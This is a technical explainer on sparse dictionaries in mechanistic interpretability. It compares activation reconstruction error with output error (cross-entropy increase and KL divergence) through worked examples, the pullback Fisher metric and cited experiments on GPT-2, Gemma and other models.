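# Activation Reconstruction Error and Output Error in Sparse Dictionaries

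## Sparse dictionaries and two ways to measure their error

A sparse dictionary is a learned set of directions that researchers use to approximate each internal activation of a neural network as a combination of a few directions. It is one of the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse engineer trained networks into parts a person can understand. The reconstruction is almost never exact. Researchers can measure its error as the distance between the activation and its reconstruction, or as the change in the model's predictions when the reconstruction replaces the activation. Papers commonly report both, and a dictionary that does well on one measure can do badly on the other.

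### Activations, superposition and the sparse autoencoder

A transformer, the usual design for a language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token at every position. At each position it carries a vector, which has 768 entries in the small model GPT-2 and thousands in larger ones. Each layer changes this vector twice. An attention sublayer brings in information from earlier positions, and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer processes each position by itself. Each sublayer reads the current vector and adds its output to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all earlier sublayers (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*). This running sum is called the residual stream. A network's activations at a given point are the values it computes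 there for a given token in a given text.

Individual entries of these vectors rarely correspond to single concepts. A likely reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties of the input, such as being in Arabic script) than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction nearly at right angles to the others. This works as long as few features are active at once, because the interference between them then stays small. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated superposition in small networks.

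If activations are sums of a few directions drawn from a long list, it should be possible to learn the list. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the standard way to try. It takes an activation x, computes a strength for each direction in the dictionary, and adds the directions up again in those proportions:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The top line is the encoder. Each row of W_enc tests the activation for one direction, and the ReLU function sets every negative result to zero, which leaves most entries of z at zero. The bottom line is the decoder. The columns of W_dec are the directions, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The dictionary has more directions than the activation has dimensions, often many times more. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) decomposed the activations of the 512 neurons in a one-layer model's MLP with dictionaries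 of up to 131,072 directions.

Training minimizes a loss with two terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The squared distance ‖x − x̂‖² penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The other term, the sum of the strengths in z, penalizes the use of many directions, and the coefficient λ sets its weight. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) describes a flaw in this penalty: scaling the decoder up by a constant and the encoder down by the same constant shrinks the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Practitioners prevent this by fixing the decoder columns at length one or by weighting each strength by its column's length. The penalty also biases all strengths toward zero, including those of directions that belong in the reconstruction. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) avoided both problems by using a TopK rule, which keeps the k largest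 strengths and sets the rest to zero, and training on the squared distance alone.

In every variant, the loss depends only on x and x̂, not on what the later layers do with x. Bricken and colleagues counted this as an advantage, because each direction's effect on the model's output can then serve as an independent check. It also means that standard training penalizes two errors of equal length equally, regardless of their effect on the model's predictions.

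A transcoder has an encoder and decoder like an SAE's, but it reads the input of an MLP sublayer and learns to predict that sublayer's output. Its loss therefore replaces ‖x − x̂‖² with ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖², where TC(x) is the transcoder's prediction. A transcoder can replace a step of the network's computation, whereas an SAE describes the network's state at one point. Dunefsky and colleagues wanted this property for tracing circuits, the chains of features that produce a particular behavior. With SAEs, how a feature before an MLP affects one after it depends on the input. With transcoders, the direct effect of one feature on a later one is the earlier feature's activation times a fixed number computed from the weights. Some later work uses cross-layer transcoders. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that these are trained jointly, and that each reads one MLP's input and predicts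 contributions to the outputs of all later MLPs.

### Splicing

To find out what a reconstruction error does to the model, researchers put the reconstruction into the model and let it run. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which accompanied a large public release of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, calls this splicing. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) write the procedure out layer by layer in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. In words:

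1. Run the original model on a text and record its next-token probabilities p at each position.
2. Run it again on the same text, stop at the chosen layer, and take the activation x at each position.
3. Pass x through the dictionary and put the reconstruction x̂ in its place.
4. Let the remaining layers run on x̂, with their weights unchanged, and record the new probabilities q.
5. Compare q with p, or compare how well each predicts the token that actually came next.

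Only the activation has changed between the two runs, so every difference between p and q comes from the error x − x̂. Later attention sublayers carry information between positions, so an error at one token can change the prediction many tokens later. With a transcoder, the procedure is the same except that the model adds the transcoder's prediction to the residual stream in place of the MLP's output.

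### Measures of activation error

The simplest measure is the mean squared error, the average over many tokens of the squared distance:

MSE = E‖x − x̂‖²

(Some implementations also divide by the number of dimensions.) The raw number means little by itself, because doubling the scale of the activations quadruples it, and activations differ greatly in scale between layers and models. Researchers therefore divide it by the error of a trivial reconstruction that always returns the mean activation x̄. The result is the fraction of variance unexplained:

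FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

Explained variance is 1 − FVU. A dictionary that always outputs the mean scores 0%, and a perfect one scores 100%.

Not all papers use the same formula for explained variance. *Llama Scope* (2024), a similar release for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, defines it as 1 − ‖x − x̂‖²/‖x‖², without subtracting the mean. The difference can be large. Suppose the mean activation has squared length 9, the activations scatter around it with variance 1, and the mean squared error is 0.5. The centered formula gives 50%, while the uncentered one gives 95% because it also counts how well the dictionary reproduces the mean.

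Neither version means much without the number of directions the dictionary needed. The measure of that is L0, the average count of non-zero strengths on one token:

L0 = E‖z‖₀

Reconstruction becomes easy as L0 approaches the dimension of the activation, but a small L0 does not guarantee insight. An infinitely wide dictionary with a separate direction for every possible activation could reconstruct perfectly with L0 = 1, but it would be of no interest, as Gao and colleagues note. Errors are therefore comparable only at similar sparsity and, strictly, similar dictionary size. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), whose benchmark *SAEBench* is now a common standard, advise training several SAEs with L0 between 20 and 200 and comparing them across that range.

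### Measures of output error

Cross-entropy is the loss that language models are trained to minimize. For one token it is −ln p(correct token), and for a text it is the average of this over all positions. The cross-entropy increase from splicing is

ΔCE = H_splice − H_orig

where H_orig is the original model's cross-entropy and H_splice is that of the model running on reconstructions. The same quantity goes by "delta LM loss" in *Gemma Scope*, which makes it the primary metric and FVU the secondary one. For a sense of scale, GPT-2 small has a cross-entropy of 3.139 on the evaluation text of Braun and colleagues, and splicing in one of their ordinary SAEs, with about 69 active directions per token, raised it by 0.145. A rise of that size multiplies the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token by about 0.87.

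Loss recovered puts the increase on a scale from 0% to 100%. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) gives it as

LR = (H_zero − H_splice) / (H_zero − H_orig)

where H_zero is the cross-entropy after zero ablation, that is, with the activation set to zero. A dictionary whose output does as much harm as a vector of zeros scores 0%, and one that leaves the loss unchanged scores 100%, though the scale is lenient wherever zeroing the activation wrecks the model.

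KL divergence compares the two sets of predictions directly and ignores which token came next:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(t) ln [p(t) / q(t)]

The sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary, and researchers average the result over positions. The divergence is the expected extra code length, in nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm), from encoding tokens drawn from p with a code built for q. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) also gives a normalized score, similar to loss recovered, that equals one minus the ratio of this divergence to the divergence that zero ablation causes. Braun and colleagues trained dictionaries to minimize the KL divergence.

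The two kinds of output error can differ on a single token. For example, suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, and A is the actual next token.

| Token | Original p | Spliced q | ln(p/q) | p × ln(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.386 | 0.555 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.4 | −1.386 | −0.139 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | | 0.416 |

The cross-entropy is −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69 both before and after splicing, so the increase is zero. The KL divergence is about 0.42 nats. Splicing has swapped the model's second most likely token with its least likely one, but cross-entropy does not reflect this because it depends only on the probability of A.

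If B had come next, the cross-entropy would have risen by 1.386, and if C had come next, it would have fallen by the same amount. The average of the three outcomes, weighted by the original model's probabilities, is 0.5 × 0 + 0.4 × 1.386 − 0.1 × 1.386, which is again the KL divergence. KL divergence is thus the expected increase in cross-entropy if the text followed the original model's predictions. On a large corpus, the two averages would be equal if those predictions matched the true frequencies of the next token in every context. Real models don't predict that well, so the two measures differ. A spliced model may by luck predict some tokens better than the original did. The cross-entropy increase measures how much worse the spliced model predicts overall, so these gains offset losses elsewhere. KL divergence measures how much its predictions differ from the original's, so it counts the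 gains as departures too. This is a reason to prefer KL divergence when the goal is to explain a particular model, including its errors.

### A share of what?

Claims about dictionaries are often stated as percentages, but these can measure different things and so aren't always comparable. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million directions on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model from Anthropic. They reported that the SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance of the activation vectors, with fewer than 300 directions active on an average token. The earlier one-layer study by Bricken and colleagues reported how much of the loss reduction provided by an MLP layer was kept when the reconstruction replaced the layer's activations. This was 79% for its main dictionary, which had 4,096 directions, and 94.5% for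 its largest. The 79% means that using the reconstruction raised the loss by 21% as much as zeroing the activations would have.

Even with the measure fixed, the choice of denominator can decide the answer. In many models a few activation entries take enormous values, and nearly all the variance then lies along a single direction, the first principal component. Delisle and Tan (2026) show in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* what this does to FVU. Let w₁ be that direction's share of the variance. The total splits into

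FVU_total = w₁ × FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁) × FVU_content

where FVU_PC1 covers the dominant direction and FVU_content everything else. SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the left-hand term nearly vanishes, and the factor 1 − w₁ then scales down whatever error remains. In the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, w₁ is about 0.999. The SAEs there explained 99.96% of the total variance and left 33.0% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Both figures are correct, and they describe the same dictionaries. Neither one tells us how much the missing third matters to the model's predictions.

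Activation error and output error also respond differently to the same change in a dictionary. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs with target L0 values of 80 and 160 on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The extra active directions barely changed explained variance but generally reduced the damage to the model's loss. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found a similar difference between the two measures. Transcoders reconstructed better than a pruned set of the MLP's own neurons, but the neurons replaced the layer more faithfully.

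When reconstruction and output metrics rank two dictionaries differently, the reason is more likely that they measure different things than that they are noisy. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compared, for each SAEBench metric, the spread between four SAE designs with the variation between training checkpoints of a single design. The ratio was 14.2 for both MSE and explained variance, 10.4 for the KL score and 8.4 for the cross-entropy score. A ratio of 2 already counts as comfortably stable, and these were the most stable metrics in the benchmark.

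The claim that a dictionary explains 95% of a model is ambiguous. The 95% could be a share of the variance of the activations at one layer, or of the predictive performance that passes through that layer. It could also be a share of the steps by which the model produces its predictions, which neither kind of error measures directly. Bricken and colleagues list other candidates, including the fraction of the model's "true features" that the dictionary has found, if such a set exists, and call this the question they are "least able to answer".

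Many uses of a dictionary do not require it to be complete. A researcher who wants one direction to steer a model with can test that direction and ignore what the dictionary leaves unexplained. Completeness matters for a more ambitious aim, which Elhage and colleagues tie to safety. Being confident that a model will never deliberately deceive its users requires a claim about all of its features, and finding that some are harmless is not enough. The ability to list every feature would be a large step toward showing that certain circuits do not exist. An unexplained remainder weakens any such claim, and its size, whether measured in variance or in loss, may reveal little about what it contains. A feature that is active on one token in a million adds almost nothing to the average variance or the average loss, so a dictionary could miss it entirely and still score close to 100% on both.

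## Why equal activation errors can change the output by different amounts

The layers after a splice respond much more strongly to changes in some directions than in others, so two errors of equal length can change the output by very different amounts. A short calculation gives the size of the effect for small errors.

### From activation error to KL divergence

The error is e = x̂ − x, so splicing replaces x with x + e. We first assume that the splice changes the activation at one position and that only one prediction matters. The model's last step produces a vector z of logits, one number for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials to give the probabilities p.

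The later layers are a smooth function from the activation to the logits. A small error therefore changes the logits by approximately

Δz ≈ Je

where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each logit changes with each entry of the activation.

The next step is to express the KL divergence in terms of Δz. Let A(z) = ln Σ exp(zᵢ), so that ln pᵢ = zᵢ − A(z). Substituting this into the definition of KL divergence gives, exactly,

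KL(p ‖ q) = A(z + Δz) − A(z) − Σ pᵢ Δzᵢ

The derivative of A with respect to zᵢ is pᵢ, so the last term cancels the first-order change in A. The leading term that remains is of second order:

KL(p ‖ q) ≈ ½ ΔzᵀFΔz, with F = diag(p) − ppᵀ

F is the Fisher information matrix of the predictions, and diag(p) is the matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal. The product ΔzᵀFΔz equals Σ pᵢΔzᵢ² − (Σ pᵢΔzᵢ)², which is the variance of the logit change Δzᵢ when token i is drawn from p. If every logit rises by the same amount, this variance is zero and the softmax output doesn't change.

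Putting the two steps together gives

KL(p ‖ q) ≈ ½ eᵀGe, with G = JᵀFJ

*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves this in full, and *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) gives a compact version in which the neglected terms shrink as the cube of the error's size. The formula needs only the network's first derivatives. As *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) points out, KL divergence is at its minimum when e = 0, so the term containing the network's second derivatives vanishes there and G is the exact matrix of second derivatives of the KL divergence.

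G is called the pullback Fisher metric because it carries a measure of distance between predictions back to the activations. *Prompt Geometry* (2026) describes such pullbacks as standard in the geometry of deep generative models.

In the three-token example from the previous section, splicing swapped the probabilities of B and C (0.4 and 0.1). The logit changes for A, B and C are 0, −1.386 and 1.386, and their variance under p is 0.788. Half the variance gives a predicted KL divergence of 0.394, and the true value is 0.416. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, made the same comparison for small perturbations at three depths in 11 models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Over 99 measurements, the ratio of measured to predicted KL divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

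### Two dictionaries ranked in opposite orders

Because G is symmetric, there is a set of perpendicular directions in which it acts as a simple list of weights. Call the weight gᵢ the sensitivity of direction i. If eᵢ is the part of the error along that direction, then

‖e‖² = Σ eᵢ² and KL ≈ ½ Σ gᵢ eᵢ²

Suppose activations vary in only two such directions. Direction 1 has variance 100 and sensitivity 0.001, and direction 2 has variance 1 and sensitivity 1. Dictionary A reconstructs direction 1 perfectly but always returns the mean for direction 2. Dictionary B reconstructs direction 2 perfectly but has a mean squared error of 20 in direction 1.

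| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error in direction 1 | 0 | 20 |
| Squared error in direction 2 | 1 | 0 |
| FVU | 1/101 ≈ 1% | 20/101 ≈ 20% |
| KL divergence (nats) | ½ × 1 × 1 = 0.5 | ½ × 0.001 × 20 = 0.01 |

B has 20 times the activation error of A and one fiftieth of the output error. Training on squared distance would favor A. (A divergence of 0.5 nats is large for a small-error formula, but dividing both sensitivities by 100 brings it down to 0.005 and leaves the comparison unchanged.)

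The same calculation works for any number of directions. Let S = E[eeᵀ] be the second-moment matrix of the errors, which records how large they are in each direction and how they vary together. If G is the same for every token, then

E[KL] ≈ ½ tr(GS) and MSE = tr(S)

where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Dividing one by the other gives

E[KL] ≈ ½ ḡ × MSE, with ḡ = tr(GS)/tr(S)

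The factor ḡ is the average sensitivity of the directions in which the dictionary makes its errors. MSE and KL divergence are guaranteed to rank two dictionaries the same way only if ḡ is the same for both. If the dictionary with the lower MSE has the higher ḡ, the ranking reverses when the ratio between their ḡ values is larger than the ratio between their MSEs. In the example, A's MSE is one-twentieth of the other dictionary's, but its ḡ is 1,000 times as high.

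Reversals also occur with real dictionaries. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) introduced SAEs that keep the largest strengths across a batch of tokens, so some tokens get more directions than others. On Gemma 2 2B, these SAEs reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU SAEs, which zero every strength below a threshold. But they increased the cross-entropy less than JumpReLU SAEs did only at the setting with an average of 16 active directions. At the other settings, the JumpReLU errors were larger but, if the small-error formula holds, lay in less sensitive directions or on less sensitive tokens.

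Another problem with MSE is that it depends on the units of the activations. Picozzi notes that any invertible linear change of activation coordinates, if the later layers undo it, changes the distances between activations but not the model's behavior. If we shrink direction 1 in the example by a factor of 10, stretch direction 2 by a factor of 10, and adjust the later layers to compensate, the variances become 1 and 100, and the sensitivities become 0.1 and 0.01. Dictionary A now has an FVU of 99% and dictionary B one of 0.2%, but their KL divergences are still 0.5 and 0.01. The particular coordinates of a trained network may well reflect something about how it works, but its predictions alone don't determine them.

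### How uneven the sensitivities are

If G were close to a multiple of the identity matrix, the output would be about equally sensitive in every direction, and equal activation errors would change it by similar amounts. Wang and colleagues computed G exactly at four layers of GPT-2 small, on 100 contexts per layer, and found that the largest sensitivity was between 49 million and 95 million times the smallest. They also calculated an effective rank, which would be 768 if all directions were equally sensitive and 1 if the output were sensitive to only one. The median was 18 at layer 3 and 131 at layer 11. On Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions, it was between 3 and 6. That estimate covers only the 50 dimensions that their approximation retained, so it could not have exceeded 50.

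The ratio between the most and least sensitive directions overstates the problem, because no realistic error lies entirely in the least sensitive direction. It is fairer to compare an error in the most sensitive direction with an equally long error spread evenly over all 768 directions. The measurements imply that, for small errors, the error in the most sensitive direction changes the output at least 20 times as much as the evenly spread one at layer 9 of GPT-2 small, and over 100 times as much at layer 3.

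In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) added random perturbations to activations in GPT-2. The length of a perturbation correlated only weakly with the resulting change in cross-entropy, and its effect varied by up to three orders of magnitude with its direction. The perturbation's dot product with the gradient of the loss predicted the change better, especially at later layers and for smaller perturbations. From layer 3 onward, the loss also changed faster along the difference between two real activations than along random directions. The model therefore tends to be more sensitive to the directions in which real activations vary, which gives some support to a method that reconstructs variance.

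Correcting for G may help less than these ratios suggest. Wang and colleagues used the correction for steering, which means adding a vector to an activation to change the model's behavior. They tried to make an inflected form of a verb more likely while changing the other predictions as little as possible. Compared with the same procedure using the identity matrix in place of G, their method reduced the unwanted KL divergence by a median factor of 1.3 on GPT-2 small. The factor was 1.8 for Llama and 2.5 for Qwen at the early and middle layers, but there was no significant gain at the deepest layers they tested in those two larger models. However, these comparisons are with a baseline that already used the Jacobian to find the direction that changed the verb form fastest.

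### What a small activation error guarantees

A small activation error does limit the output error, though loosely. For logit changes of any size,

KL(p ‖ q) ≤ ¼‖Δz‖²

The proof starts from the exact expression for KL divergence above, which is the gap between A and its tangent at z. By Taylor's theorem, this gap equals ½ ΔzᵀF\*Δz, where F\* is the Fisher matrix at some point on the line from z to z + Δz. The product ΔzᵀF\*Δz is again a variance of the logit changes, with tokens drawn from the probabilities at that point. If the smallest change is a and the largest is b, this variance is at most (b − a)²/4, whatever the probabilities. Since (b − a)² ≤ 2(a² + b²) ≤ 2‖Δz‖², the variance is at most ½‖Δz‖², so the KL divergence is at most ¼‖Δz‖².

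The factor of one quarter can't be lowered, because two tokens with probability 0.5 each come arbitrarily close to it when their logits move slightly in opposite directions. *Constrain Alignment with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) gives a factor of one half for small changes, because it takes the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix to be 1 when it is at most ½. That bound is correct but twice as large as necessary.

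To turn this into a guarantee from activation error, let L be the largest factor by which the later layers can stretch a change in the activation, anywhere between x and x̂. Then ‖Δz‖ ≤ L‖e‖, and so

KL(p ‖ q) ≤ ¼L²‖e‖²

Yin and colleagues derive a bound of the same form to justify a fine-tuning method that penalizes changes in SAE strengths instead of the KL divergence, which takes more compute. Their bound multiplies the squared change in the strengths by M²/2, where M is an upper bound on how much the map from strengths to logits can stretch a vector.

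A perfect reconstruction therefore preserves the predictions, and the KL divergence approaches zero as the MSE does. For an imperfect dictionary the guarantee is weak, because L reflects the most sensitive direction and is squared in the bound. In the two-direction example, the highest sensitivity is 1, so dictionary B's squared error of 20 implies only that its KL divergence is at most about ½ × 1 × 20 = 10 nats, which is 1,000 times the actual value.

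The bound is also loose because ‖Δz‖² counts every token in the vocabulary, including the many that have almost no chance of coming next. Suppose a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, and an error raises half of the logits by 0.1 and lowers the other half by 0.1. Then ‖Δz‖² is 500 and the bound is 125 nats. But the true KL divergence is at most (b − a)²/8, where a and b are the smallest and largest changes in any logit, and here that is 0.005 nats.

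A low KL divergence does not guarantee a good reconstruction. If J maps some direction to zero, or to an equal shift in all logits, a small error along that direction changes the activation but, to first order, not the predictions.

### Where the approximation fails

The quadratic formula assumes a small error, but the errors of real dictionaries often aren't small. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.999 and a second token 0.001. The variance that defines F is then close to zero, so the formula predicts little change in the output. For an error that lowers the gap between the two logits by 7, it gives a KL divergence of 0.024 nats. The error actually lowers the first token's probability to about 0.48, and the true KL divergence is 0.73 nats, 30 times as much. The formula can also overestimate the divergence. If both tokens start at 0.5, it gives 6.1 nats for the same change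 in the gap, but the true value is 2.8.

Wang and colleagues derive a radius within which the quadratic formula is guaranteed to be accurate to a chosen tolerance. This radius is proportional to the smallest sensitivity among the directions considered, so it is tiny when sensitivities are very uneven. In tests on a synthetic softmax model, their steps were typically 82 to 1,183 times this radius, yet the steering direction computed from G was still almost identical to the exact optimum, with a median cosine similarity of at least 0.997. This suggests that G can still indicate which directions matter when steps are too large for it to give the right KL divergence, although a synthetic model is weak evidence about a transformer. Olmo and colleagues raise one reason for doubt, which is that real activations may sit on plateaus where the local gradient is a poor predictor of the effect of larger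 changes.

The trace formula also assumes that G is the same for every token, but G varies because J depends on the context and F on the prediction. In the measurements by Wang and colleagues at layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the effective rank ranged from 39 to 152 across the middle half of contexts. The average KL divergence therefore also depends on whether the errors are largest on the tokens where the model is most sensitive. For example, a single direction might have a sensitivity of 1.9 on half of the tokens and 0.1 on the other half. A dictionary with a squared error of 2 on the sensitive tokens and none on the rest has an average KL divergence of 0.95. If the errors fall on the other half instead, the average is 0.05. In both cases, the MSE and the average sensitivity are 1.

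Splicing also replaces the activations at all positions at once. Attention carries these errors forward, so the logits at position t change by approximately the sum of the contributions from that position and every earlier one:

Δzₜ ≈ Σ Jₜₛ eₛ, summed over s ≤ t

Here Jₜₛ is the Jacobian from the activation at position s to the logits at position t. *Jacobian Scopes* uses this kind of Jacobian to measure the influence of a single earlier token. Squaring the sum produces cross terms between positions, which MSE lacks. Suppose each of 100 errors would cause a KL divergence of 0.00001 by itself. If their contributions to the logits are unrelated, the cross terms average out and the total is about 0.001. If the contributions are identical, the logit change is 100 times that of a single error and the total is about 0.1. A dictionary that makes the same mistake at every token, for example by omitting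 a direction that is active throughout a text, can therefore change the output much more than its error per token suggests.

### Training on a weighted error

*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) sets out the pullback Fisher metric for SAEs. Training minimizes Euclidean distance, which need not preserve distances between predictions. The paper calls this an objective–metric mismatch and distinguishes it from a basis–manifold mismatch, the difficulty of approximating a curved set of activations with sums of a few straight directions.

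Their experiments provide evidence about what limits activation error, but not output error. They analyzed 844 Gemma Scope SAEs, covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and found that the geometry of a layer's activations predicts how quickly reconstruction improves as the dictionary grows. Their measures of geometry, such as intrinsic dimension and curvature, all use the Euclidean metric. The pullback metric is "not computed or used" in the experiments, because evaluating the Jacobian at every activation requires a lot of computation. The curvature results may not hold under the pullback metric, since curvature depends on the metric.

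The obvious remedy for the mismatch between the training objective and the evaluation metric is to train on eᵀGe, which does not require the full Jacobian. For a next token y, let g be the gradient of −ln p(y) with respect to the activation. If y is drawn from the model's own predictions, the average of (gᵀe)² is exactly eᵀGe. We can therefore estimate eᵀGe by sampling a token, backpropagating its loss and squaring the dot product of the gradient with the error. The gradient doesn't depend on the dictionary, so it could be computed once and stored. However, training on this term alone would put little or no penalty on errors in directions that barely affect the output, and the reconstruction could end up so far from x that the approximation breaks down. The loss therefore still needs to include some ordinary squared error.

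Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) proposed a loss of this kind. It keeps the squared error and the sparsity penalty and adds two terms based on the gradient g of the model's loss on the actual text. One, proportional to |gᵀ(x − x̂)|, penalizes errors that should change the loss. The other encourages the dictionary to explain the loss with few directions. In a brief test on a one-layer transformer, the features looked about as good as ordinary ones. Anthropic presented this as an open problem and did not consider the test conclusive.

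Olmo and colleagues found that putting gradients in the loss tended to be unstable and expensive, so they put them in the encoder. Their gradient SAE is a TopK SAE trained on reconstruction error as usual, but it chooses which k directions to keep by a different score:

zᵢ + β zᵢ |dᵢᵀg|

where dᵢ is the decoder column for direction i. The added term estimates how much the loss would change if the direction were switched off, and β sets its weight. The dictionary thus favors directions that matter to the output, even when their strengths are small.

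At layer 7 of GPT-2 small, these SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary TopK SAEs and added slightly less to the model's loss. With 32 active directions per token, 34% of their directions were dead (almost never active), compared with 43% for TopK. The clearest difference was in steering, where adding one of their directions to an activation raised the probability of its associated tokens over five times as much, on average, as adding a TopK direction did. Three human raters found the two kinds of direction similarly interpretable. These SAEs also added less to the loss than TopK SAEs did across several sizes of GPT-2.

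However, some of the improvement in the loss comparison may come from information that an ordinary SAE doesn't have. The gradient is computed from the loss on the actual next token, so the choice of directions depends on a token that the model has yet to predict. This is less of a problem for the steering result, because steering uses the learned directions without the encoder.

Picozzi reports that correcting for the Fisher metric itself improves dictionary learning, along with steering, model editing and fine-tuning. These results suggest that weighting the error helps, but the improvement in output error that Olmo and colleagues measured is small compared with the thousandfold differences they found between directions. A dictionary that already reconstructs most of the variance may capture many of the sensitive directions even without weighting. A local gradient may also be too inaccurate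 for errors of realistic size. If so, the alternative is to run the rest of the model on each reconstruction and train directly on the KL divergence.

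## The case for judging a dictionary by its activation error

Most SAEs still learn from activation error alone, and there is a good argument for judging them by it as well. An activation has uses beyond predicting the next token in an evaluation text. Later layers also use it on texts that nobody has tested, and researchers apply probes to it, which are small classifiers that detect one property of the input. An accurate reconstruction serves all of these purposes.

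### A requirement that covers every later use

If x̂ = x, then f(x̂) = f(x) for every function f, including the rest of the model, a probe, and a fine-tuned copy of the later layers. Splicing tests only the rest of the model, and only on the evaluation texts, so the predictions can stay the same even when x̂ differs from x.

For example, suppose a model stores a person's birthplace in a direction that later layers use only if a question about birthplaces follows. If the evaluation set contains no such question, a dictionary can drop this direction without causing any output error, but it will still have an activation error on every text that mentions a birthplace.

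Activation error also limits what can go wrong with an imperfect dictionary. Suppose a later use reads the activation along some direction u of length one and obtains the number uᵀx. The reconstruction changes this reading by uᵀe. Over all possible directions, the largest change is ‖e‖, which occurs when u points along the error. If every direction is equally likely, the average squared change is

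E(uᵀe)² = ‖e‖²/d

where d is the dimension of the activation. MSE is therefore d times the expected squared error of a reading along an unknown direction. This is a reason to weight all directions equally when we don't know what the reconstruction will be used for. The sensitivities in the matrix G come from one model's next-token predictions on one set of texts, and they give almost no weight to a direction that matters only elsewhere.

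This argument's weak point is its assumption that every direction is equally likely to matter. A trained network reads some directions much more than others, and a useful probe detects something that the network represents.

### Reaching the right output by another route

A dictionary can also produce the right predictions while misrepresenting the activation. Because the residual stream is a running sum, a vector added at a middle layer can persist to the last step and affect the logits directly. Suppose a middle-layer activation contains one direction for France and one for capital cities, and later layers combine them to predict "Paris". A dictionary could leave out both and add the direction that directly raises the logit for "Paris". The prediction would be correct, but the dictionary would misdescribe the middle layer, where the model has not yet computed the answer.

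Activation error penalizes this substitution heavily. If the three directions are perpendicular and each has strength 1, the squared error is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, while a vector of zeros would give an error of only 2. A measure based on the output alone would give the substitution a perfect score. The risk is greatest for end-to-end dictionaries, which learn from the output error.

### Cost

Training on activation error requires the language model only to produce activations. Researchers can run it once on a corpus, save the activations at the chosen layer, and train many dictionaries on them. Delisle and Tan saved five million activations per model and trained each SAE for 20,000 steps on batches of 4,096. Each SAE used each activation about 16 times on average, without rerunning the model.

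Researchers can also shuffle saved activations, so that each batch mixes tokens from many unrelated texts. Training on output error doesn't allow this, because the attention sublayers after the splice need the activations of a whole text in order. It also requires running the later layers forward and backward at each step to get gradients. Braun and colleagues reported that their end-to-end SAEs were 2.5 times slower to train than ordinary ones.

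### Do the two errors fall together?

The low cost would be of little use if a lower activation error did not usually bring a lower output error. Gao and colleagues tested this with SAEs on GPT-2 small and GPT-4. They held L0 at 128, varied the number of directions in the dictionary, and found that MSE had a clean power-law relationship with both the KL divergence and the increase in cross-entropy. For KL divergence, this means

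KL ≈ c × MSE^α

with the same positive c and α for every dictionary size. In the notation of the previous section, the average sensitivity ḡ is about 2 × KL/MSE, so it is proportional to MSE^(α−1). It may change as the dictionary grows, but it changes smoothly, and never by enough to reverse a ranking. Someone choosing among dictionaries of one design, at one layer and one L0, can therefore use MSE and expect the same answer that KL divergence would give.

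The constant differs between designs. At the same MSE and L0, TopK SAEs damaged the model's predictions less than ReLU SAEs and the other designs in the comparison. The GPT-4 results agreed with those for GPT-2 small, although Gao and colleagues were less confident in the GPT-4 runs. MSE thus understated the advantage of TopK but still favored the better design. But in the previous section's comparison of BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs, the design with the lower activation error usually had the higher output error.

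A second experiment by Gao and colleagues is better evidence of a causal link because it changed only the strengths of the active directions. They took trained SAEs, froze the decoder and the set of active directions for each token, and adjusted the strengths to minimize the squared error. This also noticeably reduced the increase in cross-entropy for both ReLU and TopK SAEs, although the adjustment did not use the model's output. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) introduced a design that chooses the number of active directions for each input. On GPT-2 small, this design had both a lower normalized MSE and a smaller increase in cross-entropy than its competitors, on two text corpora and at every dictionary size.

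The relationship fails in some other comparisons that Gao and colleagues made:

- **Changing k after training.** When they ran a TopK SAE with many more active directions than it had in training, MSE became substantially worse, but the model's loss changed less.
- **Comparing layers.** In GPT-2 small, the damage from splicing increased with depth all the way to the end. Normalized MSE also rose through most of the network but then fell at the last two layers.
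- **Comparing token positions.** The activation at the first position of a text was the easiest to reconstruct, by normalized MSE, but errors there did more damage to the predictions than errors at other positions.

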